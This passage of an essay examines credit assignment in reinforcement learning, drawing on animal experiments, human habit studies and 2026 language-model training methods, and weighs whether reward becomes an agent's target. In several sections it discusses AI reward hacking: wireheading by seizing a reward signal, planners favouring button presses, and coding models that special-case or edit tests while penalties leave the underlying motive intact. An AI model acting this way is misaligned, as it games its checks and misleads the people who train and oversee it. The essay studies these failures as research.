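Economists have found something similar with money. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Someone who discounted every day by the same factor would not switch. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting, because the value of a reward falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, found nearly the same pattern in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay. The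 pattern was stronger when they made the problems more complex, and in people who chose inconsistently or were unsure of their answers. They conclude that much of it comes from mistakes in evaluating complicated options.

This supports the claim that people can seem to discount future rewards when they don't. It doesn't support the shard explanation in particular, because difficulty with a calculation differs from a want that depends on context.

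### Delayed reward in animals

Experiments on rats also separate learning across a delay from willingness to wait. In *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, rats had two levers, and every press of the active one earned a reward, either at once or after a delay. Delays slowed learning, as expected if the trace fades. Some of the rats had damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, a proposed site of the brain's critic. These rats learned as well as the others when the reward came at once, but less well when it was delayed. This is roughly what one would expect if the region helps carry credit across a delay, but it doesn't show that the region does so by predicting value.

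Damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, had a different effect. In *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice*, rats with this damage pressed the lever less than healthy rats when the reward came immediately. When the reward was delayed, they did as well as healthy rats, and slightly better at 20 seconds, though that difference was not statistically significant on its own. Delay therefore harmed their learning less than usual, yet they were more impulsive when choosing between rewards. If impatience came only from credit fading over time, rats whose learning was less harmed by delay should also have been more patient.

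The damage may have helped by weakening the rats' memory of their surroundings. A healthy rat that waits in a box for 20 seconds may give the box some of the credit for the food, leaving less for the lever.

No single rate of fading fits all animal learning. Garcia's rats connected a taste with illness an hour or more later, while delaying a reward by seconds slowed lever pressing. The brain's rule for assigning credit seems to depend on which kind of event came before which kind of outcome, as well as on the time between them.

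### One score for every token

Reinforcement learning on language models often uses no discount and no critic. GRPO, for example, roughly corresponds to setting both γ and λ to 1, so the first token of an answer gets as much credit as the last. The 2026 survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter answers.

Giving every action in a run the same reward or penalty works less well for agents, meaning models that act over many turns by running code, searching the web or using other tools. Zhang reports that agent runs often take 10 to 100 turns or more and use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one set-up for fixing software bugs, runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a wrong tool call on the third turn ruins the run, dozens of sensible later actions get the same penalty as the mistake.

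In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with GRPO on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. At the peak, over 40% of the actions that recurred in identical situations got positive credit in some attempts and negative credit in others. Between 39% and 47% of attempts reached at least one milestone but failed the task, and earned the same zero reward as attempts that achieved nothing.

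A move can receive conflicting credit across attempts and still be credited correctly on average. Suppose that a good first move leads to success 60% of the time and the group average is 50%. The move gets +0.5 in six attempts out of ten and −0.5 in the other four, an average of +0.1, which is correct. Equal credit makes learning noisy, but on average it still favours the better move. The longer the task, the more attempts it takes for the noise to cancel.

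Equal credit matters to an account of values because it reinforces everything in a successful attempt. When a model solves a problem after 20,000 tokens, the update strengthens the decisive insight along with the false starts, the stock phrases and any stated intentions, such as the intention to pass the tests in the perfect-labels experiment.

### Locating the decisive step

Several methods from 2026 try to credit only the actions that contributed to the outcome. One approach is to return to an earlier point and try again. If two attempts start from the same situation and end differently, the difference must come from what happened after that point. Zhang proves that this comparison gives an unbiased estimate of an action's effect if the situation is the same and both attempts continue by the same rules.

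Records of past runs can't always replace such a comparison. In a concrete version of Zhang's example, a hidden coin toss determines which of two tools an agent uses, and every run succeeds. The records would be identical whether the first tool always works and the second works only when the coin picks it, or the reverse. But if the agent chose a tool regardless of the coin, choosing the first over the second would raise the chance of success by 50 percentage points in one case and lower it by the same amount in the other.

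In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), the model finds its own mistake. It attempts a problem until it gets a wrong answer, then rereads its reasoning and identifies the first wrong step. It writes four new continuations from just before that step, and the update for these continuations applies only to the new text. The model also trains on four ordinary attempts at the same problem, as in GRPO.

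This method beat GRPO and the other methods compared on 7 of 10 benchmarks with one model and 6 of 10 with another. On programming problems, it reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times faster. Resetting to a random step did about as well as GRPO, so the benefit came from choosing the right step. A stronger model judged about half of the steps the model chose to be at or before the first real mistake. Corrections from those steps succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% from later ones.

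The models trained only on olympiad mathematics, but the larger model did not improve on new problems of that kind. It scored 26.0% before training, 25.0% after GRPO and 25.5% with resets. On physics questions it scored 26.9% after GRPO and 45.5% with resets, though the results varied widely over three runs. Better mathematics is unlikely to explain the physics gain.

**Milestones.** Wang and colleagues divide each run at milestones, which are events the environment can detect, such as picking up the right object. Within each stretch, the algorithm multiplies credit by 0.95 for each step back from the milestone, as in the five-action example. It compares an action only with actions from runs that reached the same milestone, and adds the usual score for the whole run. A later failure therefore takes less credit away from an early success. On the longest ALFWorld tasks, whose shortest solutions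 take more than seven steps, the small Qwen model succeeded 92.9% of the time after training with this method, compared with 53.5% after GRPO.

The method works only where the designer can say what counts as progress. Because it rewards that progress directly, a model rewarded for picking up objects could learn to pick up ones it doesn't need, like the agents that collected spare keys.

**Pivot points.** *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the model diagnose a failed run, restart at the turn where things went wrong, and continue with written advice on what to change. The update leaves out the turns that both attempts share. The paper reports relative improvements of 5% to 52% over other methods on household, shopping, science and mathematics tasks. Better timing of credit can't explain all of this improvement, because the method also triples the weight of successful runs. It removes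 the advice before training too, so the model learns to behave without the advice as it did with it. This is a form of recontextualization, which has its own effects.

A fourth method needs no second attempt. In *RELACE*, Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) calculate the probability the model assigns to each of its actions, first with the original prompt and then with the outcome added. An action gets more credit for a success if adding that outcome raises the action's probability. With a small Qwen model, the method succeeded on 96.35% of ALFWorld tasks and 79.43% of tasks in an online shopping simulation, 5.47 and 5.60 percentage points more than GiGPO, an earlier method that compares actions taken in the same situation. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, who report results for GiGPO that are several points lower. Chakrabarti and Indurthi note that their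 weights measure an action's relevance in hindsight, not its causal contribution.

Resets and hindsight scoring suggest an answer to Udell's puzzle about adults who recognise old mistakes without any new reward. The model uses its general knowledge to judge a record of what it did, and the judgement affects which actions change. A person with a good memory could do something similar, and get better at it as they understand the world better. This leaves open whether the brain turns such judgements into lasting changes in what someone wants.

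### Success rates and motives

All four methods are designed to improve task success, and the gains above measure only that. They don't show whether a model trained with more precise credit pursues anything different from one trained with equal credit. Experiments on motives, such as the perfect-labels study and Brown and Young's work on sequences of goals, vary the prompts or the goals, not how credit is spread over time.

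The reset method would allow a fairly direct test of whether reward strengthens what the model was writing and representing at the time. Suppose that a model begins by writing that it will get the tests to pass by any means, makes a mistake in its code, and then corrects it honestly after a reset. GRPO would reinforce the opening statement along with the honest solution, while the reset method would reinforce only the text after the reset. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same honest solutions, giving credit for the whole text in the first copy and only for the part after the reset in the second. They could then give both copies tasks where cheating is easy. If reward has the proposed effect, the first copy should cheat more often.

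## Learning with and without a model of the world

There are two broad kinds of reinforcement learning. A *model-free* learner stores how well its actions have turned out and repeats the ones that worked. A *model-based* learner also predicts what each action will lead to, and uses those predictions to choose. Rani Moran, in *Model-Based Inference of the Past Guides Model-Free Credit Assignment*, gives the example of someone driving home who hears that an accident has blocked the usual road. The driver's stored tendency still favours the usual turn, because it has always worked. A driver who also has a model of the roads can see that the turn won't work today and plan another route.

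REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO are model-free because they adjust the probabilities of actions without predicting their consequences. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) compares acting on a trained policy to looking something up, with no reflection at the moment of choice.

A learner can also use a model to help assign credit, by working out what caused an outcome. This use is independent of planning. A chess program can search through future moves and still credit every move of a won game equally. Conversely, a person can work out which of several actions earned a reward and retain only a stronger urge to repeat that action.

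Model-free and model-based learning tend to produce different kinds of motivation. A model-free learner acquires urges that can persist after they stop being useful, since only new experience of acting can change them. A model-based learner's wants change as soon as its beliefs do. But its model only predicts outcomes, so something else has to determine how good each outcome is, and past reinforcement may have shaped that too.

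### Working for food that has become repellent

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a test that distinguishes learning with a model of the world from learning without one. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then made some of the rats ill after they ate the food they had worked for, and others ill after they ate the free food. They returned the rats to the lever but delivered no food, so the rats could not learn anything new about what pressing earned.

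Suppose a pellet is worth 1 to a rat before the illness and −1 after it. A model-free rat has stored a value of about 1 for pressing, and the illness doesn't change this value because the rat wasn't pressing at the time. A model-based rat predicts that pressing brings a pellet, so it values pressing at −1. The rats that had become averse to the food they worked for pressed less than the rats that had become averse to the free food. The rats must have known what the lever produced, and Thorndike's bonds between situation and response do not include this knowledge.

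Adams reported in 1982 that rats trained with 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less once the food had become repellent, while rats trained with 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked it. The extra training had apparently turned a choice into a habit. Habits also form more readily when reward depends on the time since the last reward than when it depends on the number of presses.

Experimenters have had trouble showing the same effect of overtraining in people. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had volunteers press buttons for two snacks and then eat one of them until they no longer wanted it. Volunteers with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days did not. But Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that longer training had not made behaviour more habitual in any of five experiments, including attempts to repeat Tricomi's.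 A preregistered study by four laboratories, published in 2022, found no overall effect either. Its exploratory analysis suggested that training made people more habitual only if they were not very stressed to begin with.

People may still have habits that these experiments don't detect. In a 2019 study, Robert Hardwick and colleagues had volunteers practise responses to symbols for several days and then changed some of the correct responses. When volunteers had to answer very quickly, they often gave the old response, but with a little more time they gave the new one. They had formed a habit, but slower thinking usually overrode it.

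Pope and Turner's baby starts with something like a habit, the reflex of grabbing a pouch, and later comes to want juice. The rats seem to start with a want and end with a habit. These sequences are compatible because the baby is still building a model of the world, while the rats have already learned what the lever does. But they mean that more reinforcement doesn't always make a value stronger or more far-sighted, and sometimes produces behaviour that no longer serves any value the animal has.

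### Why habits take over

In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain runs model-based and model-free learning at once, and that the system with the less uncertain estimates controls each choice. The model-based system learns more from each experience, so it is more reliable early on, but each step of its predictions can add error. The model-free system learns slowly, because information about a reward has to spread back to earlier actions over many trials, but it can then use the learned values directly. With enough practice in a stable environment, it becomes the more reliable of the two.

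This accounts for Adams's result and for some exceptions. Actions close to the food, such as going to the food tray, tend to stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training. A model needs only one or two steps to predict their outcomes, so little error builds up and the model continues to guide them. The theory also implies that an agent's motives can differ from one act to the next. For example, a rat may press the lever out of habit but then refuse the pellet when it reaches the tray.

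Daw and colleagues (2011) used the *two-step task* to test the idea that both systems run at once in people. On each trial, a volunteer chose between two symbols, A and B. A led to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue screen otherwise, and B did the reverse. Each screen offered two more symbols, each of which paid money with a probability that drifted slowly over the session.

Suppose both symbols and both screens have a value of 0.5, and the step size is 0.5. A volunteer picks A, lands on the blue screen, the rare result, and wins a reward of 1. A model-free learner that assigns credit back to the first choice raises the value of A to 0.75, which makes it more likely to pick A on the next trial. A model-based learner instead raises the value of the blue screen to 0.75. It then calculates that A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675.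 It should therefore switch to B, even though it has just won after choosing A.

| After choosing A | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, reward | Repeats A | Repeats A |
| Usual screen, no reward | Switches to B | Switches to B |
| Rare screen, reward | Repeats A | Switches to B |
| Rare screen, no reward | Switches to B | Repeats A |

The 17 volunteers showed a mixture of both kinds of learning. They repeated rewarded choices more often overall, as a model-free learner would, but reward had less of this effect after a rare screen. Brain scans of the striatum, which receives dopamine signals, also reflected both kinds of prediction. Daw and colleagues had expected the striatum to carry only model-free errors, so the two systems seem less separate in the brain than the 2005 theory suggested.

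The mixture may come partly from volunteers misunderstanding the task. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that volunteers who got fuller instructions chose in an almost entirely model-based way. They also showed that a purely model-based learner with a wrong idea of the task can produce the apparent mixture. The opposite error is also possible, because a model-free learner that tracks which screen has recently led to rewards can look as if it is planning. Behaviour in this one task is therefore weak evidence about how many learning systems a person has.

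### A cue that became attractive overnight

In a study published in 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that the appearance of one lever meant sugar water in the mouth, and that another lever meant a solution several times saltier than a rat will willingly drink. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever and shrank from the salt lever. Robinson and Berridge then gave them drugs that depleted their bodies of salt, which had never happened to these rats before. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it about as eagerly as the sugar lever. They hadn't tasted salt since becoming depleted, and they received none during the test.

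A temporal-difference critic cannot easily do this. Every past appearance of the lever had lowered its value, so a stored value would keep the rats away until they tasted the salt and liked it. Adding the body's salt level to the critic's inputs would not be enough, because the critic would have had no training at low levels and nothing would have led it to reverse its estimate there.

The experiment is also awkward for shard theory. Past reinforcement gave these rats a reason to avoid the lever, yet they wanted it. Pope and Turner can attribute the new want to an inborn circuit for salt, but the sugar circuit in their account responds only to a chemical on the tongue. The salt circuit seems to have responded to a taste the lever only led the rats to expect, so it must have had access to something they had learned. If many inborn circuits can do this, credit assignment explains less of what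 animals want.

Not every want updates this way. Bernard Balleine found in 1992 that when hungry rats learn to press a lever for food, a later change in their hunger alters how much they press only if they have already eaten that food in the new state. They had to learn by experience what the food was worth when they were full. This result fits Pope and Turner's account better than the salt result does. In the salt experiment, the rats approached the lever as a signal and had never done anything to earn the salt. An inborn appetite may act directly on signals, while deliberate actions depend on values the animal has learned.

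### Working out which action earned the reward

Psychologists usually associate the model-free system with learning from the past and the model-based system with planning for the future. Moran found this division puzzling, because people also use their models to interpret the past. In his example, someone asks a colleague for help and gets it, without knowing that she tends to help only when she is in a bad mood. They would learn to ask her at any time. If they later hear that her son had a car accident that morning, they can infer that she was in a bad mood and learn to ask when she is in one.

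Moran, Mehdi Keramati, Peter Dayan and Ray Dolan tested this with a game set in a castle. Volunteers chose between pictures, each of which opened its own sequence of rooms that might contain rewards. Sometimes a volunteer chose a pair of pictures, and the game secretly used one of them at random. The volunteer could identify that picture only from the rooms that opened.

The reward strengthened the volunteers' tendency to choose the picture they could infer more than their tendency to choose the other picture in the pair. A model-free system working alone would not have favoured either. Moran concludes that the two systems can cooperate, with the model-based system inferring what happened and the model-free system storing the result.

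The first prediction of the credit assignment account is that values attach to what the learner was representing when the reward came. The inference from the rooms took place after the choice, so beliefs about the past can also direct the credit. Two people who do the same things and get the same rewards could therefore acquire different urges if they disagree about what earned the rewards. Someone who was wrong about the cause would strengthen the wrong habit.

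### When a planner's target is reward

A planner that evaluates each future by the reward it contains will pursue reward. The clearest case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter devised in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, weights simpler ones more heavily, and discards those that don't fit its observations. It then takes the action with the highest expected total future reward. No real machine can carry out this calculation. Turner accepts that AIXI explicitly maximises reward and would *wirehead*, meaning seize control of its reward signal and keep it high. He thinks this has no practical relevance because he knows of no real training method that approaches AIXI as systems improve.

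Practical planners can come closer to this than a policy network does. Some learn a reward model, which predicts the reward in each imagined situation, and choose the plan with the highest predicted total. They therefore optimize the reward model's output, which may not match the real signal. Suppose Turner's robot has put away trash ten times, and a trainer pressed the reward button each time. A reward model could fit this history by predicting a reward of 1 for each piece of trash in the can, or for each press of the button. A plan to press the button 100 times would score 0 under the first model and 100 under the second. Whether the planner favors that plan therefore depends on how the reward model learned to divide credit between the trash and the button press, which always occurred together in training.

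A search program can also have a different target from the network that proposes its options. In the forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, one participant gives the example of sampling several answers from a language model and returning the one that a reward model scores highest. The procedure as a whole selects for reward, even if the language model that wrote the answers does not optimize for it.

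The disputed case is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network estimates who will win from a position, and a tree search uses these estimates to explore the most promising moves. In his 2022 essay, Turner wrote that he didn't expect such a system to optimize reward. The search favors moves that lead to whatever the network has learned to rate highly, which could be something that merely correlated with winning in the past. He suggested that the key factor is how much of the computation is search done at the time of acting.

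The writer gwern, whose argument with Turner prompted the forum discussion, thinks the search removes this difference. If the network overrates capturing a queen and the capture loses by force in three moves, a search three moves deep will find the loss. With enough search, the tree reaches the ends of games, where the actual result replaces the estimate. He points out that Go programs of this kind will give up territory to make the win safer when they are ahead, which a program that had learned to value territory for its own sake would not do.

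The argument from unlimited search is correct, but real searches stop long before most games end and rely on the network's estimate for the rest. The earlier AlphaGo also played simulated games to the end and used their results. AlphaZero dropped those games, so its search uses true results only where a line of play reaches the end of the game. The participant who cites DeepMind's description is therefore wrong to say that AlphaZero still plays them.

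Board games can't settle the disagreement. In AlphaZero's search, winning and receiving a reward of 1 are the same event, and the tree contains only legal moves, so no plan can get that reward without winning. A program that valued winning and one that valued the reward itself would therefore play identically. We could tell them apart only if the planner's model included the machinery that delivers the reward.

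### The scope of Turner's essay

On 18 September 2023, Turner added a notice to *Reward is not the optimization target* stating that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient algorithms such as PPO and REINFORCE. He didn't withdraw the wider claim. He writes in the essay that he has considered a few model-based set-ups and thinks the main lessons carry over, although the set-up will substantially affect which values grow.

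Critics reply that the restriction leaves out the learners that matter most. Seth Herd, who has worked on dopamine and decision-making, argues that people are model-based at least for important decisions, and that any highly capable AI will be too. He therefore predicts the opposite, that smart reinforcement learners will pursue reward.

People do not obviously optimize for reward. Herd concedes that they sacrifice themselves for others, and that most say they would refuse a machine that gave them a simulated life of perfect experiences. He thinks they do optimize for reward, but badly. Someone who imagines entering the machine also imagines their family's grief, and this vivid image outweighs all the pleasures to come because people add up future rewards crudely. In his view, a more rational person would be more likely to enter.

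Herd's explanation is possible but hard to test, because it can explain any refusal as a miscalculation. It also leaves open what the person is calculating. If the imagined grief counts heavily because the person cares about their family, Turner would say that they rejected the plan because of a learned value. If it counts because they expect to feel bad, they are pursuing something closer to reward. But someone in the machine would not know about the grief or feel bad about it, so an accurate forecast of their own reward should ignore it. People who still refuse after thinking this through are evidence for Turner's view.

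The critics disagree about whether language models are model-free. Herd accepts that they are, in Turner's sense, but expects developers to turn them into agents with explicit goals. Another participant in the same discussion thinks they are model-based even before reinforcement learning, because they have learned to imitate the writing of people who plan.

Both descriptions can be true, since one is about the training algorithm and the other is about the network it produces. Developers train language models with PPO, GRPO and similar algorithms, which the notice explicitly covers. The objection that it excludes today's language models is therefore wrong about how reward changes their weights. The objection is stronger when applied to what the trained model does, because the update can build on a network's existing ability to plan and its existing concept of reward. Partly for this reason,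 Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

### Planning in networks trained without a model

A model-free algorithm can produce a network that behaves like a model-based learner. *When is reward ever the optimization target* includes an argument for this based on a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a high reward. If a simple network with no inputs is trained with REINFORCE until it nearly always picks the left lever, and the levers are then swapped, the network keeps picking left. If the left lever now gives a reward of 0 and there is no baseline, those choices don't change the weights, and the network can only begin to recover when it happens to pick the right-hand lever.

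Suppose we train a network that has a memory and receives a record of its recent choices and rewards, and during training we often switch which lever gives more reward. The network learns a procedure for learning which lever is better. Its weights no longer change after training, but when the better lever changes, it tries the old one a few more times and then switches.

A short calculation shows why a few failures might be enough to justify switching levers. Suppose that the good lever gives a reward 70% of the time and the bad one 10%, and that there is initially a 1% chance that the levers have just swapped. A failure is three times as likely on the bad lever, so each failure triples the odds of a swap. After four failures, the probability of a swap is 45%. After five, it is 71%, and switching makes sense. REINFORCE favours networks that behave as if they did this calculation, although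 nothing in the algorithm represents the levers or these probabilities.

Experiments support the argument. In 2016, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind used a model-free actor-critic method to train a network with memory on many versions of the two-step task. With its weights frozen, the network showed the model-based pattern, switching away from a first-stage choice that had led to reward through a rare transition. This alone doesn't prove that the network looks ahead, because tracking which second-stage state has recently been rewarded would produce the same pattern.

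Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained without a model on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes onto marked squares. Some mistakes in Sokoban can't be undone, so planning helps. Using linear probes, they found that the network represents which way it will later push each box. It formed these plans over several rounds of internal computation, extending them and revising them when a route failed. Changing the representation changed the route the network took. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the network began to solve more puzzles when given extra computation time. It is therefore inaccurate to describe this trained policy as just looking up its moves.

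The lever network and the Sokoban network differ in what they could come to pursue. The lever network receives its past rewards as an input, and training reinforces it for using them, so something like a pursuit of reward is a natural result. Probes in the Sokoban network found plans for moving boxes. This resembles Pope and Turner's story, in which a learned want comes to control planning without the learner having a concept of its reward. This finding doesn't rule out a representation of reward elsewhere in the network, which the study wasn't designed to find.

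### Does assigning credit always require a model?

In *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), Abram Demski argues that even model-free learning relies on some kind of model. He begins with the example of a company whose profits fall. Its managers can separate weak sales from high costs and trace each to part of the business. They may also decide that a recession was responsible and change nothing. Without this knowledge, they could not tell from the profit figure alone whom to promote or dismiss.

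John Holland's classifier systems, which he began working on in the 1970s, were an early attempt to manage without such knowledge. In these systems, many small rules cooperate on a task. Rules that produce good results receive money and pay some of it to the rules that activated them. Parasites soon became a problem, because a rule could accumulate money by activating useful rules while contributing nothing, much as the bystander gained influence in the three-unit network. Demski regards backpropagation as the correct version of what Holland was trying to do.

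Backpropagation computes how each weight affected an action, but it needs a separate signal of whether the action was good. Demski finds hidden assumptions in every practical method of providing that signal. Dividing experience into episodes assumes that nothing done in one episode affects reward in another. An actor-critic system has a limited model of the world, since it predicts future reward but not future situations. Policy gradient methods can credit every earlier action and let the errors cancel, but this works only if the learner repeatedly meets similar situations, which isn't guaranteed in an animal's life.

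Demski calls this difficulty the *gradient gap*. A learner that makes predictions finds out what happened, so it knows which way to change, but a learner that acts finds out only how its own choice turned out, not how the alternatives would have. Demski conjectures that learning to act therefore always needs a second system that learns to predict. He gives evolution as a counterexample, since survival and reproduction directly determine which genes spread. But an animal can't learn this way during its lifetime, because the method depends on animals dying.

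Demski presents much of this as speculation, and he uses "model" broadly, covering both the assumptions a designer builds into a training loop and the predictions an agent makes. The agent may make no such predictions, since REINFORCE can train a network that represents almost nothing about the world. But assigning credit still requires assumptions about which actions affect which rewards, and these assumptions affect what the agent comes to value. Suppose a cleaning robot saves time by damaging the floor, and the damage slows it down only in later episodes. Credit doesn't cross the boundary between episodes, so training reinforces the shortcut. If the designer made each episode long enough to include the slowdown, the same rewards would produce a more careful robot.

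If credit assignment requires a model of the world, it should improve as the model improves. In *Shard Theory*, Udell describes its apparent improvement over a lifetime as probably the largest human phenomenon that shard theory can't neatly explain, and allows that such explanatory failures might falsify the theory.

Udell suggests that shards might influence which memories and thoughts the brain's predictive learning trains on, and so strengthen themselves or weaken their rivals. Avoiding dwelling on a temptation would be an example, though he considers the idea underexplained. Moran's experiment offers a more concrete mechanism, because it shows people using a model to credit one action over another. But the volunteers had just received a reward and made the inference within a single trial, so the experiment doesn't explain how people recognise mistakes years later.

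### Reward as evidence

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, rejects the standard assumption, shared by most of this debate, that reward both teaches a learner and defines what it is trying to achieve. He argues that nothing in people plays both roles. Inborn signals for food, sex and pain are simple enough to teach with, but if they were also the goal, science and love would be mere means to more of those signals. Sophisticated goals such as a child's happiness better describe what people are trying to achieve, but people have to acquire them by learning, and on the standard theory learning already requires a goal.

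He proposes instead that reward signals are evidence about something else, which he calls basic value. He compares them to light on the retina, which changes a person's estimate of how far away an object is, although the estimate is about the object, not the retina. Similarly, a pleasant taste raises the estimated value of a food without being what the mind is trying to obtain. Other evidence can change the estimate too. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even though they have received no reward or punishment.

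De Font-Reaulx doesn't claim that basic value exists in the world. A man might organise his life around holiness, and a psychologist could explain everything he did without believing in holiness. In the formal version, a hidden parameter fixes the basic value of each event, and the agent learns about it from what it observes. Temporal-difference learning still arrives at the right values in simple settings if the reward signal equals basic value on average. If healthy eating has basic value but the signal responds to sugar, the learned values will be wrong however long the agent learns.

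On this view, a rational agent would not wirehead, because it would be manufacturing false evidence. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a food is good for it. A good food produces a reward signal 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time. After a signal, the probability that the food is good rises to 75%. But if the agent knows that someone pressed a button that always produces the signal, the signal is equally likely whether the food is good or bad, so the probability stays at 50%.

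A policy-gradient update does not discount the reward from an accidental press of the button. An agent can discount a misleading reward only if it has a model of where rewards come from and its learning rule uses that model, so evidentialism describes a learner that uses a model to assign credit. Evidentialism also differs from shard theory because it gives the mind a single target that never changes. Shard theory has many learned influences and no underlying target, so a change in what someone wants need not correct an earlier mistake.

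Drugs and compulsive scrolling are hard cases for evidentialism. People who know why a drug feels good can still crave it, whereas a learner that treated reward as evidence should discount the feeling. De Font-Reaulx says that people can screen off manufactured reward once they know its source, as they can with an optical illusion. But in many illusions the lines still look unequal after someone has measured them, and only the person's judgement changes. Knowing where a reward came from may likewise change what people decide without changing the stored urge.

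## Punishment and extinction

Two ways to get rid of an urge that is no longer useful are to penalise it (punishment) and to stop rewarding it (extinction). Either can change what a learner does, but the computations behind the old behaviour may survive. Training a network to remove a bad motive may therefore change its behaviour while leaving the motive in place.

### How a penalty fades

In a policy-gradient update, a penalty is any outcome below the baseline. Averaging the softmax update over all the actions the agent might take gives the expected change in the score z of an action a:

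E[Δz(a)] = α π(a) A(a)

where A(a) is the action's true advantage, the difference between its average reward and the policy's average reward.

Suppose a bad action is worth 0, a good one is worth 1, and the learning rate is 1. If the agent takes the bad action with probability p, its average reward is 1 − p. The bad action's advantage is then −(1 − p), and the average update against it has size p(1 − p).

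| Probability of the bad action | Its advantage | Average push against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.0099 |

The correction for each mistake doesn't get weaker as the bad action becomes rarer. When the action has a probability of 1% and the baseline is 0.99, a single occurrence lowers its score by 0.98. But it occurs only once in 100 attempts, so the average reduction is about 25 times smaller than at 50%. With a learning rate of 0.1 and every step equal to the average update, the action's probability takes about 66 steps to fall from 50% to 10%, another 475 to reach 1%, and another 4,500 to reach 0.1%.

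A harsher penalty speeds this up without changing the pattern. If the bad action earns a reward of −9 instead of 0, every push is ten times larger, but it still shrinks as the action becomes rare. With GRPO and eight answers per prompt, once the probability of a bad answer is 1%, 92% of groups contain none to penalise.

A penalty also doesn't indicate what to do instead, so the probability it removes goes mostly to whatever else was already likely. Suppose a coding model writes special cases for the tests 50% of the time, edits the test file 40% of the time, and solves the problem honestly 10% of the time. With a learning rate of 1 and no baseline, a single penalty of 1 for a special case cuts special cases to 30%, but it raises editing the test file to 59% and honest solutions only to 11%.

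### What the penalty leaves in place

Penalties spread blame over everything that was active, just as rewards spread credit. Suppose a model's score for cheating is the sum of two weighted inputs. The first input is the output of the computation behind cheating, and its weight is 2. The second is a cue that is present only in training, and its weight is 0. Both inputs are 1, so the score is 2 and the model cheats 88% of the time.

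Each penalty lowers both weights by the same amount. By the time the model cheats only 1% of the time in training, the weights are −1.3 and −3.3. In a setting without the training cue, only the first weight counts, so the model cheats 21% of the time. If there had been three training cues instead of one, the first weight would have fallen only to 0.35, and the model would cheat 59% of the time in the new setting.

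Through backpropagation, penalties can also change the computation that feeds the first weight. But this effect fades too as cheating becomes rare, so a network can almost stop cheating in training while that computation remains largely intact.

### When the reward stops

Extinction depends heavily on the baseline. Without one, an agent keeps pressing a lever that no longer gives a reward, as in the earlier example of the swapped levers.

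Now suppose that a critic still expects a reward of 1. The agent has two options and presses with probability 0.9. The policy's learning rate is 1 and the critic's step size is 0.5. If the agent happens to press on every trial, this is the result:

| Unrewarded press | Reward the critic expected | Probability of pressing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.867 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.860 |
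| 4 | 0.125 | 0.855 |
| Many more | Close to 0 | 0.851 |

The habit weakens until the critic learns to predict no reward. After that, each press brings exactly the reward the critic predicts, so the rest of the habit remains. If the critic learned more slowly, the habit would have more time to weaken.

When lever pressing stops being rewarded, the update weakens whatever the agent does while the critic still expects a reward, whether or not that is pressing. If no action is rewarded, these effects cancel on average, because no action is better than another. For pressing to fade reliably, an alternative has to be worth more. Suppose each press carries an effort penalty of 0.1 and resting carries none. When the agent presses 90% of the time, the average push against pressing is 0.009, a tenth of the push that favoured pressing when it earned a reward of 1 with no penalty.

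### Punishment in animals

In 1932, Thorndike gave up the idea that punishment mirrors reward. He reported that reward always strengthened a connection substantially, while punishment "weakened it little or not at all". More recently, volunteers in *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence* largely neglected punishments when learning what to do, although punishments were as informative as rewards. People can still learn from a punishment they treat as worth nothing, because it falls below what a correct choice usually brings and so acts as a penalty.

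William Estes reported in 1944 that adding electric shocks to extinction made animals stop responding sooner, but that they responded more again once the shocks ended. *Aversive control versus stimulus control by punishment* (Shahan, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) explains that this helped persuade psychologists that punishment has only indirect and temporary effects. In 1966, Nathan Azrin and William Holz offered another interpretation. The animals received shocks only while responding earned nothing, so the shocks may have signaled that no reward was available, and ending them removed that signal. If so, Estes's result is weak evidence about how long the effects of punishment last when responding still earns a reward. Estes continued to doubt that punishment directly weakens an association, and later wrote that theories based on this idea "have not fared well".

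How long suppression lasts depends partly on how severe the punishment is. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018), a review, reports that mild and moderate punishers suppress only part of the behaviour, and that their effect sometimes weakens as the animal gets used to them. Severe punishers can suppress the behaviour completely and permanently. But permanent suppression does not prove that the tendency has gone, since an animal that never presses the lever again cannot find out that the shocks have stopped.

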